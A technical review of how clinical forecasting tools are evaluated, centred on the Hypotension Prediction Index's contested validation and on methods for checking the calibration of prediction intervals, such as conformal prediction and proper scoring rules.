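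*Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, a review by Sidiropoulou, Tsoumpa and colleagues (2022), reports strong first results. Sensitivity and specificity were both 92% five minutes before hypotension, and 88% and 87% at 15 minutes. The area under the curve (AUC) was at least 0.95. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen moment before an event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen moment with no event after it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

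In *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) doubted the index's reported results because, at one threshold, it appeared to catch more than 60% of hypotensive events with practically no false alarms. An accompanying editorial, *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, called such accuracy arguably unlikely in an operating room, where bleeding, surgical handling and anaesthetic drugs can lower blood pressure.

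Enevoldsen and Vistisen traced the result to how the developers had picked their examples. For an event, the developers found at least a minute with MAP below 65 mmHg and took the reading from 5, 10 or 15 minutes earlier, whatever the pressure was then. For a non-event, they found 30 continuous minutes with every MAP value above 75 mmHg, at least 20 minutes away from any hypotension, and took the reading in the middle. A reading below 75 mmHg could therefore enter the data only as an event.

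Suppose a patient's MAP is 70 at 100 moments, and hypotension follows 30 of them. An alarm that sounds below 75 would be right 30 times out of 100. HPI's selection keeps the 30 in the test as events but drops the other 70, because non-events need a MAP above 75, so the same alarm is now right every time. The selection has removed the hard cases for a doctor, in which a patient's MAP stays just above the hypotension threshold and then recovers.

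Enevoldsen and Vistisen also tested the effect on simulated blood pressures. When they deleted the non-events below 75 mmHg, current MAP went from a modest predictor to a strong one, and its curve took on the same odd shape as HPI's. The simulation shows that this selection could produce the published result, but not how much of HPI's accuracy it accounts for.

The selection may have damaged the model as well as the test. If every training example with a MAP below 75 is an event, the current MAP predicts events perfectly in that range, and the other waveform features can only make the predictions worse. A model trained on such data would learn to copy MAP. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, a 2025 review, cites a study of 100 surgical patients in which the rank correlation between HPI and the MAP at the same moment was 0.99. This doesn't prove that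 HPI is redundant, because it could still lead MAP by a useful minute or so, but the burden of proof is on the developers.

Most of the later validation studies did not help. Of the eight that Enevoldsen and Vistisen found, three used the original selection and three more showed the same skewed curve without explaining how they had chosen non-events. Only one, a study of 255 surgical patients, compared HPI with current MAP. Five minutes ahead, the AUC was 0.926 for HPI and 0.807 for MAP. This is the best early evidence for HPI, and Sidiropoulou and colleagues report that the study included pressures between 65 and 75 mmHg. However, HPI's curve was skewed and MAP's was not, and Enevoldsen and Vistisen could not explain the difference from the published methods.

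An Italian study led by Marco Ranucci avoided the restriction by taking readings before non-events as well as before events. HPI's AUC fell to 0.768, although the study had only 23 patients and 77 events. Its PPV was 12.6% at a threshold of 85, whereas the original paper reported 93.2% at a threshold of 39. A nurse can't use either PPV to judge how likely an alarm is to be right, because the researchers' selection determined how common events were in both studies.

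### The developers' replies

In the original paper, the developers argued that false alarms in patients whose pressure ends up between 65 and 75 are not an important limitation, and might even be useful because these patients are close to hypotension. That defence is much weaker if the alarm leads clinicians to give a drug, because these patients would then be treated for hypotension that never occurred. Sidiropoulou and colleagues reply that most HPI studies found no increase in high blood pressure or drug use, although their own trial did find more high blood pressure.

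The company's researchers addressed the criticism of the method in *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index* (Davies, Jian and colleagues, 2024). They acknowledged that the original validation had started from selected events and left out a "grey zone", and they reanalysed data from nine earlier studies in two ways. A backward analysis starts from an event or non-event and looks back at the earlier score, while a forward analysis starts from the score and looks at what happened next. The journal article, *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* (Davies, Sessler and Jian, 2024), covers HPI and other measurements of the circulation at 5, 10 and 15 minutes.

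Moving to a forward analysis is the right correction because it counts every alarm, including those before a harmless dip in MAP to 68 mmHg. But HPI can score well in a forward analysis and still provide no information beyond MAP. Enevoldsen and Vistisen had asked researchers to test HPI and MAP on the same moments, with the same definition of an event, and to treat the difference in performance as HPI's clinical value. In a 2024 position paper, *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, they repeated that HPI may have learned almost exclusively from MAP.

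### HPI against an ordinary pressure alarm

*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison that the critics wanted. It used recordings from 91 adults who had non-cardiac surgery at an Amsterdam hospital between 2018 and 2020, with HPI hidden from the clinicians. The recordings covered 21,109 minutes and contained 448 hypotensive events by HPI's definition. Patients were hypotensive 12.1% of the time.

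HPI's monitor sounds the alarm when the score reaches 85 and shows a pop-up window if the score stays that high for 40 seconds. Rellum and colleagues compared both alerts with simple alarms at every MAP threshold from 70 to 75. They counted an alert as correct only if it remained active until hypotension began.

| Alert | Average warning (minutes) | PPV | Events missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPI 85 or above for 40 seconds (pop-up) | 2.59 | 55.6% | 1.1% |
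| HPI 85 or above, immediate | 2.39 | 30.6% | 1.1% |
| MAP below 70 | 1.75 | 32.1% | 1.4% |
| MAP below 71 | 2.11 | 30.6% | 0.4% |
| MAP below 72 | 2.23 | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| MAP below 73 | 2.83 | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| MAP below 74 | 3.21 | 24.6% | 2.1% |
| MAP below 75 | 3.52 | 20.5% | 3.0% |
| MAP below 72 for 40 seconds | No difference from pop-up | 50.2% | 0.5% |

The pop-up's largest gain in warning time was about 35 seconds (0.58 minutes), over the MAP alarm at 70 mmHg. Warning times did not differ at 72 and 73 mmHg, and the alarm at 75 mmHg gave about 20 seconds more warning than HPI. The pop-up's main advantage was its PPV, which was well above that of any immediate MAP alarm.

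Most of that advantage came from the 40-second wait. Without it, HPI's PPV was about 31%, roughly the same as for the MAP alarms at 70 and 71. When Rellum and colleagues added the same wait to the MAP alarm at 72, its PPV rose from 27.3% to 50.2%. The delay filters out brief dips that correct themselves, and it doesn't require machine learning.

The remaining gap of about five percentage points may be due to chance. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 55.4% to 55.8% for the pop-up's PPV, but with 448 events in 91 patients, the sampling error should be at least a few points in either direction. The study also had no record of treatments, so Rellum and colleagues inferred them from sudden rises in pressure. Any treatment they missed could have made a correct alarm look false.

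They do not conclude that hospitals should drop HPI. Current monitors don't offer a 40-second delay on the MAP alarm, and nobody has tested such an alarm in a trial. Still, HPI now needs to be shown to work better than a delayed alarm, because a maker can add a delay to a monitor for far less than a hospital pays for special sensors. Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues report a similar result in the title of another prospective study in surgical patients, *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, which compared HPI with a MAP threshold.

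Simple rules can also fail badly. Rellum and colleagues tried a straight-line forecast, which assumes that the change in MAP over the last few minutes will repeat. If MAP was 74 ten minutes ago and 70 five minutes ago, the rule predicts 66 now. Over a one-minute interval it missed more than half of the events, and over five minutes it missed 96%, because a small rise just before a fall is enough to make the rule predict another rise.

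### HPI in intensive care

Results from surgery may not hold in the ICU, where patients are sicker and staff monitor them for days. Van der Ven, Terwindt and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of a machine-learning algorithm to predict hypotension in mechanically ventilated patients*, recorded 41 ventilated COVID-19 patients in Amsterdam for 2,822 hours, again with HPI hidden from staff. They analysed the recordings forward in time. When HPI had stayed above a threshold for a minute, they checked for hypotension in the next 20 minutes, then moved on by 20 minutes to avoid counting the same event twice. They excluded periods in which a sudden rise in blood pressure suggested treatment.

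At the usual threshold of 85, the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 64% and a median warning time of 4.1 minutes. At 90, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the PPV was 69% and the median warning time was 3.9 minutes. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) was 0.95, so the AUC can still be high in a forward analysis.

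Tol, Terwindt and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension*, applied almost the same method to 282 patients who were breathing without a ventilator, 242 of them in intensive care and the rest in a recovery unit. At a threshold of 85, the positive predictive value was 85% and the median warning time was 160 seconds.

The higher PPV does not mean that HPI worked better in these patients. Tol and colleagues report a PPV of 71% for a threshold of zero, which amounts to an alarm that is always on. In the COVID-19 study, the same alarm had a PPV of 30%. HPI therefore added 14 percentage points in Tol and colleagues' patients and 34 in the COVID-19 patients. Neither study compared HPI with a MAP alarm.

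The newest ICU study, *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* (Monard, Ferlay and colleagues, 2026), tested HPI on a harder task, predicting instability in 40 patients in Lausanne while a continuous dialysis machine removed fluid from their blood, which often lowers blood pressure. Instability meant a MAP below 65 for a minute, a new or sharply increased dose of vasopressor, or clinical signs that the patient was not tolerating fluid removal. Over 1,243 hours, HPI had an AUC of 0.89, a sensitivity of 99.7% and a PPV of 54.7%, and it gave an average of 103 seconds' warning.

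Much of this performance came from patients who were already hypotensive. The average MAP at the time of a correct alarm was 63.4 mmHg, so HPI was often detecting hypotension rather than predicting it. A long episode could also add a correct prediction to the total every 20 seconds. Monard and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only new alarms and new events, each at least 60 minutes after the previous one. Instability followed 33 of the 147 new alarms (22.4%), and an alarm preceded only 34 of the 174 new events.

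Under the strict 60-minute rule, an alarm that started a little too early could count as a miss. With a gap of only three minutes, instability followed about 31% of new alarms, and an alarm preceded about 37% of new events, both still far below the headline figures. New events are what matter for early warning, because staff don't need a forecast to know that a MAP of 63 is low.

These choices can even change which model ranks best. *Methodological insights on building and evaluating models for early warning of hypotension* compared several models on data from cardiac and non-cardiac surgery. Their ranking depended on whether the test included periods of ongoing hypotension or medical intervention. The paper concluded that excluding these periods better reflected the intended use. That makes sense for hypotension that has already begun, but excluding treated periods is more problematic because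 doctors often treat the patients for whom an alarm would have been right.

### A good trajectory and a poor event score

PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN forecasts the vital signs themselves, but it identified half as many time windows before an event as plain logistic regression did. Other results that Nie and colleagues published in September 2026 help explain the gap.

The model's average error was comparable to that of the best of 13 forecasters. Its forecasts of mean arterial pressure over six hours were off by an average of 7.67 mmHg. Of the 6,882 patients, 553 had the event. The model's risk score predicted it with an AUC of 0.603, compared with 0.650 for a neural network trained directly on the event and 0.640 for logistic regression.

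A low average error mostly reflects accuracy during stable hours. PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN predicted the direction of change correctly only 45% of the time, and its errors were larger in the 24 hours before an event than in patients who never had one. The event label may also depend on information that six vital signs don't capture, such as laboratory results.

Counting patients instead of time windows can make the score look better than it is. When Nie and colleagues allowed alerts on 5% of windows, the score flagged 32% of the patients who went on to have the event. But the data set holds about eight windows per patient, and random alerts on 5% of windows would flag roughly a third of patients with eight windows. The median warning time was 17.2 hours, but the forecasts extend only six hours, so a typical early flag cannot have come from a forecast of the event itself.

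Nie and colleagues also report a higher score on a sample in which events were more common. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV across all alert thresholds. A random score gets a value equal to the share of windows that precede an event. In the natural test set, that share was 1.04% and the model scored 0.0174. In a secondary analysis, they chose comparison windows that resembled the event windows. Events then made up 8.07% of windows, and the score rose to 0.1505.

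Nearly all of this almost ninefold rise came from the higher share of events, and none of it would carry over to the ward. Relative to guessing, the model went only from about 1.7 times as good to about 1.9 times. Nie and colleagues say that the two figures are not comparable. Matched samples can help researchers study which signs distinguish sick patients from similar stable ones, but a hospital needs the natural rate of events to know how many alerts will be false.

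### What the reporting standards require

Two standards now cover studies of this kind. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, is a 27-item checklist of what authors should report about a prediction model, whether they used regression or machine learning. PROBAST+AI, from 2025, helps readers judge the quality of a model's development and the risk of bias in its evaluation. Its four parts cover participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis.

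Under TRIPOD+AI, the authors of a forecasting study have to report:

- where the data came from, the dates, and who was eligible
- how they defined the outcome and the predictors, and when each was measured
- how they divided the data between development and evaluation, and how the two sets differ
- how they handled missing values
- whether they changed the balance of events and non-events, why, and how they corrected the probabilities afterwards
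- the model's performance, including its calibration, with confidence intervals

Rellum and colleagues state that they followed the checklist. It covers only reporting, so a paper can meet every item and still describe a biased test. PROBAST+AI is the tool for judging the test itself. Its users consider whether the researchers included and excluded patients appropriately, defined the outcome independently of the predictors, and accounted for their sampling method in the analysis. They also consider whether every predictor would be available at the time of use.

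HPI's original validation predates both standards, and an assessor applying PROBAST+AI would have good reason to rate its risk of bias as high. The developers used MAP, a candidate predictor, to decide which readings could count as non-events, and they reported a PPV from a sample with an artificial share of events.

Neither standard sets a minimum accuracy or requires authors to compare their model with a MAP alarm. A hospital considering a forecasting product should therefore ask the maker for that comparison. It should use unselected ICU patients, apply the same delay to both alarms, and count only new events.

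## Checking that prediction intervals are calibrated

A clinician who sees "MAP 62 mmHg, 95% interval 50 to 74" needs to know whether about 95% of such intervals contain the value later measured. The tests in the previous section don't measure this, because they apply only to a single forecast value or an alarm.

Prediction intervals are calibrated if their coverage, the share that contain the true value, matches the stated probability. Of 1,000 intervals labelled 95%, about 950 should contain the later measurement. Event probabilities are calibrated if events occur as often as predicted. For example, hypotension should follow about 30% of the forecasts that give it a 30% chance.

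### How models produce intervals

TFT-multi predicts percentiles using quantile regression, and the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles is an 80% prediction interval. Training fits these percentiles to the training patients' data. But as Wang and colleagues point out, quantile regression has no formal guarantee that the interval will contain 80% of new patients' values, and it tends to do badly on data unlike the training data.

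He and Chiang counted how often the true values fell within TFT-multi's prediction intervals. These intervals contained more of each patient's readings than those of two other forecasting models, but all three models did worse at the second medical centre. They also compared the central forecasts with the measurements and found limited calibration for breathing rate, SpO2 and temperature, despite small average errors.

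To build an ensemble, developers train several copies of a model from different starting points and use the spread of their forecasts to measure uncertainty. Dropout produces a similar spread from one model by running it several times, each time with a random part of the network switched off. Dropout takes less time to train than an ensemble but more time to produce each forecast.

The spread shows only how much the copies' forecasts differ. Ten copies may all forecast a MAP of 70 mmHg while the patient's pressure swings by 10 mmHg with pain or coughing, so the raw spread can be much too narrow. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) tested several methods on slowly changing biomarkers, including the volume of part of the brain. Quantile regression, dropout and an ensemble trained on resampled patients all fell short of the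 target coverage until the researchers added a conformal correction.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from errors that the model has already made on patients held back for the purpose. It works with any forecasting model and, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), needs only minimal assumptions about the data. The split version has five steps:

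1. Divide the patients into a training group and a calibration group.
2. Train the model on the training group, then leave it unchanged.
3. Run it on the *n* calibration patients and record each absolute error, *s* = |*y* − *ŷ*|, where *y* is the true value and *ŷ* the forecast.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the tolerated failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error *q̂*.
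5. For a new patient, show the interval from *ŷ* − *q̂* to *ŷ* + *q̂*.

Suppose a hospital has 19 calibration patients, with one forecast from each, and the sorted MAP errors in mmHg are

1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 18.

For a 90% interval, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th error is 13. If the model forecasts a MAP of 68 for the next patient, the interval is 55 to 81. For a 95% interval, *k* is 19, the 19th error is 18, and the interval is 50 to 86. With only 18 calibration patients, *k* would still be 19, but there would be no 19th error, so the method could not give a finite 95% interval.

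The extra 1 in the formula stands for the new patient. If that patient is like the other 19, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th calibration error. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is inaccurate, though an inaccurate model gets wide intervals.

The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration groups the hospital might have drawn. With a group of 19 patients, the actual coverage for future patients has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points and roughly a one in twelve chance of being below 80%. With 1,000 calibration patients, the standard deviation is about one point.

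Plain split conformal prediction also gives every patient the same width. The normalised version divides each calibration error by an estimate of the model's uncertainty for that patient, *u*(*x*), such as the spread of an ensemble:

*s* = |*y* − *ŷ*| / *u*(*x*).

The interval then runs from *ŷ* − *u*(*x*)*q̂* to *ŷ* + *u*(*x*)*q̂*. If *q̂* is 2 and the forecast is 68 mmHg, a steady patient with an uncertainty of 4 mmHg gets an interval of 60 to 76 mmHg, and an unsteady patient with an uncertainty of 10 mmHg gets one of 48 to 88 mmHg. Varying the width this way helps only if *u*(*x*) is larger when the forecast is less accurate.

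Another option, conformalised quantile regression, starts with the two percentile lines and uses the calibration patients to move both outwards or inwards. If the lines are at 60 and 74 mmHg and the correction is 3 mmHg outwards, the interval becomes 57 to 77 mmHg. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (2026) compared the two designs on ambulance travel times. Intervals with a fixed margin and a target of 90% covered only about 83% of the longest quarter of trips, which are the hardest to predict. Conformalised quantile regression covered between 88.9% and 91.6% in each quarter of trips.

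### What the guarantee assumes

The conformal guarantee requires the calibration patients and the new patient to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any set of results. Readings from one ICU patient do not meet this condition, because blood pressure at noon depends on blood pressure at 11:55. *Distribution-Free Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Time Series* (2021) warns that the guarantee does not apply directly to such data. Changes in treatment practice or a move to a new hospital can also break exchangeability.

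Researchers have recovered part of the coverage guarantee. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) shows that, for some kinds of dependent data, coverage falls below the target of 1 − α by at most a small amount η. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) adapts conformal prediction to repeated measurements on the same person and restores the average coverage.

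A hospital should measure the size of its calibration set in patients, not time windows. Six patients can supply 9,000 overlapping windows, which the formula in step 4 will treat as 9,000 independent errors. But because the windows come from only six people, they are weak evidence of how the model will do on a new patient.

### Coverage, width and the size of misses

Each common measure has a blind spot, so a poor model can do well on any one of them.

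| Measure | How to calculate it | A poor model that does well on it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of intervals that contain the true value | Shows 20 to 200 mmHg for everyone |
| Average width | Upper bound minus lower bound, averaged | Shows narrow intervals that usually miss |
| Size of misses | Average distance from the true value to the nearer bound, for misses only | Misses often, but by 1 or 2 mmHg |
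| Interval score | Width, plus 2/α times the distance of any miss | Does well in many stable patients and badly in a few unstable ones |
| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | Compares the whole forecast distribution with the true value | Has accurate central forecasts but misjudges the extremes |

Forecasts with similar coverage can differ in quality, as Zhao (2026) shows in *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*. Zhao, who works at GE Healthcare, forecast how far and for how long surgical patients' MAP would be below 65 mmHg over the next 15 minutes, so five minutes at 61 mmHg counts as 20 mmHg·min. Each model gave a 90th percentile, an upper bound that should hold nine times out of ten. In the 506 test patients, coverage was 90.7% for a simple rule based on the latest pressure and 91.2% for a trained model. But the trained model's bound followed each patient's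 risk more closely, so its average penalty, calculated with the formula used to train TFT-multi, was about a quarter lower (2.196 against 2.900 mmHg·min).

The size of a miss matters because a MAP of 49 mmHg is nearly the same emergency whether the interval's lower bound was 50 or 48, but a MAP of 35 is much more serious. The interval score, where lower is better, is the interval's width plus 2/α times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. For a 95% interval, 2/α is 40, so each mmHg outside the interval adds as much to the score as 40 mmHg of extra width. If the true MAP is 58, an interval of 60 to 70 scores 10 + 40 × 2 = 90, and an interval of 50 to 80 scores 30.

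The interval score is a "proper" score, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result by giving the probabilities they really believe. So is the CRPS, which covers the whole distribution. *Beyond Static Uncertainty* (2026) gives the formula:

CRPS(*F*, *x*) = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*x* ≤ *z*])² d*z*.

*F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that MAP will be *z* or lower, and *x* is the MAP that the monitor later records. The term 1[*x* ≤ *z*] is 0 for *z* below *x* and 1 from *x* upwards, which is the forecast that would be perfect in hindsight. The CRPS adds up the squared differences between the model's forecast and this perfect one. If the model gives a single number with complete certainty, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

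Proper scores improve with accuracy and narrower intervals as well as with calibration, so an accurate model can score well despite poor calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from blood glucose forecasting. The traditional statistical method ARIMA had the best (lowest) score on an approximation of the CRPS, at 56.3 against 56.6 for the neural network TiRex. But ARIMA's stated percentiles were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 3 for TiRex.

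A larger mismatch appears in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (2026), which forecast the length of hospital stays. Two methods had the same CRPS of 2.04, presumably because they used the same underlying forecasts but built the intervals differently. One had 94.3% coverage and the other 14.1%. Their interval scores did differ, at 35.5 and 95.0 respectively.

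A hospital should ask for the intervals' coverage, their width, the size of the misses, and a score from one proper scoring rule. It should also count misses above and below the interval separately. For a 95% interval for mean arterial pressure, about 2.5% of measured values should fall above the upper bound and about 2.5% below the lower bound. If all 5% fall below the lower bound, coverage is still 95%, but the model underestimates the risk of severe hypotension.

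### Checking event probabilities

The usual check for event probabilities is a reliability plot. Researchers group forecasts by predicted probability and plot each group's average prediction against the share of its forecasts that were followed by the event. Suppose 400 forecasts put the chance of hypotension between 30% and 40%, averaging 35%, and hypotension followed 100 of them. The observed share is 25%, so the model overestimates the risk in this range. The expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group.

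A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have no practical value. If events follow 1% of time windows, a model that always predicts a 1% chance matches the observed rate but can't distinguish patients at higher risk. When events are rare, nearly all forecasts also fall in the lowest-probability group, which then dominates the average calibration error. A hospital that sends staff to the bedside when the predicted risk reaches 40% should check calibration among forecasts near 40%, even if there are few of them.

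Calibration can also vary with the forecast horizon. Li and colleagues' ICare-DT model forecast whether a vital sign would cross its average value in the training data, a much milder event than an emergency. The average forecast was between 91% and 105% of the observed rate at 6 and 12 hours, but only 68% to 89% at 24 and 48 hours, so the model underestimated the later risk. It underestimated death within 48 hours far more, forecasting 0.23% on average against an observed 2.6%. Part of that gap comes from the design, which counted a death only if it came before the crossing.

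Developers can often correct such errors without retraining the model, by fitting a simple adjustment to data from held-back patients. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 combinations of event and forecast horizon in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*. The calibration slope is 1 when the spread of the predicted probabilities is right and below 1 when they are too extreme. After the adjustment, the median slope was 0.988, although individual slopes still varied.

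### When average coverage misleads

Suppose a model issues 1,000 forecasts of MAP with 95% intervals. In 900 of them the patient is stable, and the intervals have 99% coverage. The other 100 are for patients whose pressure has been falling for half an hour, and coverage is only 59%. The intervals contain the true value in 891 + 59 = 950 cases, so overall coverage is 95%. Yet 41 of the 50 misses are among the 100 forecasts that staff need most.

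These figures could arise simply because errors are about three times as large in the deteriorating patients, if every interval is the forecast ±12 mmHg and errors follow a bell curve. To give each group 95% coverage, the model would need intervals of about ±9 mmHg for the stable patients and ±29 mmHg for the deteriorating ones. With a forecast of 68 mmHg, the wider interval is 39 to 97 mmHg. That is too wide to guide a dose, but it would show the clinician that the forecast is nearly worthless at that moment, which the clinician could not see from the ±12 mmHg interval.

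*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) tested standard conformal prediction on real ICU data from MIMIC-IV, with a target of 90% coverage. The method met the target overall but fell short in several clinically important groups. Several existing methods improved coverage in those groups but often made predictions much less precise.

No method can promise 95% coverage for every individual without strong assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) cites proofs that, when patients' characteristics vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee must produce intervals of infinite average length. Developers can guarantee coverage for each of a few broad groups if they fix the groups in advance and calculate *q̂* separately for each. In the example, they would calibrate the intervals for patients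 with falling pressure using data from other such patients, provided they had enough of them.

The groups must depend only on what staff know when the model makes the forecast. If researchers instead select patients whose MAP later dropped sharply, they select cases where the forecast was probably too high, and even a perfectly calibrated model would show poor coverage.

### Breaking the results down

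For a blood pressure forecast, the natural first step is to check coverage within bands of current MAP. Coverage between 65 and 75 mmHg is especially important because small errors there can affect whether staff prepare for hypotension. Splitting each band by whether MAP has recently been rising, steady or falling would reveal the problem in the 1,000 forecasts.

Coverage needs to be measured separately at each forecast horizon, because errors grow with time and the intervals may not widen enough to match. In the world model of Li, Wang and colleagues, the 80% prediction intervals covered only 65.5% of values at 72 hours. Recalibration raised coverage to 81.4%, but this is an average over 14 clinical variables, so coverage for some of them could still be well below 80%.

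A monitor that shows the forecast as a shaded band can also mislead, because a 95% band may have the right coverage at each point while the patient's whole path leaves the band much more than 5% of the time. If the band had 12 points over an hour and the errors at those points were independent, the path would stay inside only 54% of the time. Real errors tend to persist from one point to the next, so the true figure should be higher, but still below 95%. Makers should state whether the band's coverage applies to each point or to the whole path.

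Calibration should be reported separately for patients with and without a vasopressor, and for the period after a change in dose, because a model may have learned what usually happens under one pattern of care and produce intervals that are too narrow under another. Age, sex, reason for admission and the share of missing readings are also sensible ways to divide the results.

Coverage measured in a small group of patients is imprecise. With one forecast from each of 100 patients, a measured coverage of 95% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and with 30 patients it is about eight. Extra windows from the same patients help much less than extra patients. Zhao accounted for this by drawing 2,000 random samples of patients, keeping each patient's windows together, and recalculating the results for each sample. A hospital can do the same for coverage. If the resulting range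 for deteriorating patients runs from 75% to 99%, the hospital cannot yet tell whether the intervals are calibrated for them.

### Fitting the interval to the patient

Wang and colleagues tried to make the interval width follow each patient's situation more closely than normalised conformal prediction does. They start with the Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate, which involves training one neural network to forecast vital signs, then a second, the decoder, to rebuild the inputs from the first network's internal representation. The decoder should rebuild familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the forecast may be poor. The system can calculate this error without waiting for the true outcome.

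Normalised conformal prediction needs a single uncertainty figure, so it has to add up the rebuilding errors for heart rate, blood pressure and the other inputs. A strange heart rate can then disappear among normal readings. Wang and colleagues keep the errors separate and turn them into an interval in two ways:

- **Gaussian copula.** The method ranks each type of error among the validation patients, maps the ranks onto bell curves and fits a joint distribution to all of them. For a new patient, the known rebuilding errors narrow down the likely forecast error. The 95th percentile of that forecast error, converted back to the original units, sets the half-width.
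- **Nearest neighbours.** The method finds the *k* validation cases with the most similar rebuilding errors and applies the conformal formula to their forecast errors alone.

Neither method keeps the exact guarantee of split conformal prediction, because the copula method relies on a fitted distribution and the second method chooses calibration cases that resemble the new case.

The researchers tested both on two ICU datasets, with a coverage target of 95%. The original MIMIC database, from the 1990s, had 57 usable patients. The model used five minutes of data to forecast their three blood pressures, heart rate, breathing rate and SpO2 one, two and three minutes ahead. The PhysioNet Challenge 2012 dataset had 2,485 patients. For these, the model used five hours of hourly data to forecast three blood pressures, heart rate and urine output one, two and three hours ahead. The researchers compared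 both with normalised conformal intervals built on six uncertainty estimates, including dropout and the summed reconstruction error.

| | MIMIC, 1 to 3 minutes ahead | PhysioNet, 1 to 3 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Windows for training, validation and testing | 38,769; 8,765; 12,032 | 11,608; 1,244; 12,253 |
| Best overall | Nearest neighbours and Gaussian copula | Gaussian copula, closely followed by normalised conformal with the summed rebuilding error |
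| Coverage | Closest to target with the two new methods | Better with the copula than with the summed error; poorer with nearest neighbours |
| Width | Slightly wider with the two new methods | Narrowest with the copula |

"Best overall" refers to a combined score that adds the average width, the average size of misses and 1,000 times the squared gap between coverage and a target of 95.1%. The weight of 1,000 largely determines the ranking. Intervals with 90% coverage add 2.6 to the score for the coverage gap, whereas intervals that span the vital sign's entire range add only 1 for width. Weighting coverage this heavily is defensible in intensive care, but a different weight could put a different method first. The main comparison also rescales every measure from best to worst at each horizon, so it ranks the methods without showing how close any of them came to 95%.

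Wang and colleagues attribute the different results to the data. Minute-by-minute readings contain short local patterns, which makes similar past cases easy to find. Errors in the hourly data were closer to a bell curve, which suits the copula. They also point to PhysioNet's smaller calibration set. With a 95% target and fewer than 39 neighbours, the conformal formula returns the largest error among them, so one outlier can set the interval's width. Their usual rule, the square root of the number of validation windows, would have given 35 neighbours on PhysioNet, but they used 80.

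However, the MIMIC calibration set had far fewer patients than PhysioNet's. It held a tenth of 57 patients, or about six, and the test set held about 11. PhysioNet's validation set held a tenth of the patients in one of the challenge's two groups, probably more than a hundred. The success of nearest neighbours on MIMIC is therefore based on very few patients. Because the two datasets differ in patients, sampling and forecast variables, the study can't show which difference mattered.

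Rebuilding error also correlated only moderately with actual forecast error. The correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship, fell from 0.43 at one minute to 0.37 at three minutes on MIMIC, and from 0.28 at one hour to 0.23 at three hours on PhysioNet. The other five estimates tested had lower correlations. An interval based on rebuilding error can flag some bad forecasts, but it will miss many others, and it will miss more at the longer horizons that give staff time to act.

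### Deterioration and long horizons

Calibration seems to be worse when patients are deteriorating, though there is little direct evidence. *Physiology as Topology* (Liang and Chen, 2026) describes PhysioCircuit, a system of language models that each represent one organ. It forecasts whether each organ will improve or worsen and places the patient in one of eight phases. Its expected calibration error was 0.0141 when organs were moving in opposite directions and 0.0153 during decompensation, when the body can no longer compensate for the illness. In the baseline and recovery phases, the error was 0.0049 and 0.0057, about a third as large.

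Liang and Chen also applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant (1.4 here) to make its probabilities less extreme. This cut the overall error from 0.0747 to 0.0305. They don't explain how the figures for separate phases relate to the overall ones, so the ratio between the phase figures is more informative than their size. PhysioCircuit forecasts phases rather than blood pressure, but a model of vital signs is likely to show the same pattern, and a single correction for all patients can't be relied on to remove it.

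General-purpose forecasting models, trained on data from many fields, can be relatively well calibrated on medical data despite their lack of medical training. Adler and colleagues tested five of them, including an older version of the TimesFM model that came close to OmniTFT's accuracy on ICU patients. They measured the average gap between each stated percentile, from the 10th to the 90th, and the share of true values below it. For heart rate, the general-purpose models had gaps of 5 to 8 percentage points, compared with 12 for N-BEATS, a neural network trained on the same data, and 20 for ARIMA. For glucose, their gaps were 3 to 5 points, compared with 9 for N-BEATS and 14 for ARIMA. The intervals from N-BEATS and ARIMA were too wide.

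Some models feed their own forecasts back in as if they were real measurements when they have to forecast further ahead than they can in one pass. All the models that did this became overconfident. Drawing many possible futures and continuing each one separately reduced this overconfidence. TiRex and YingLong, which can make long forecasts without this feedback, tended to be better calibrated.

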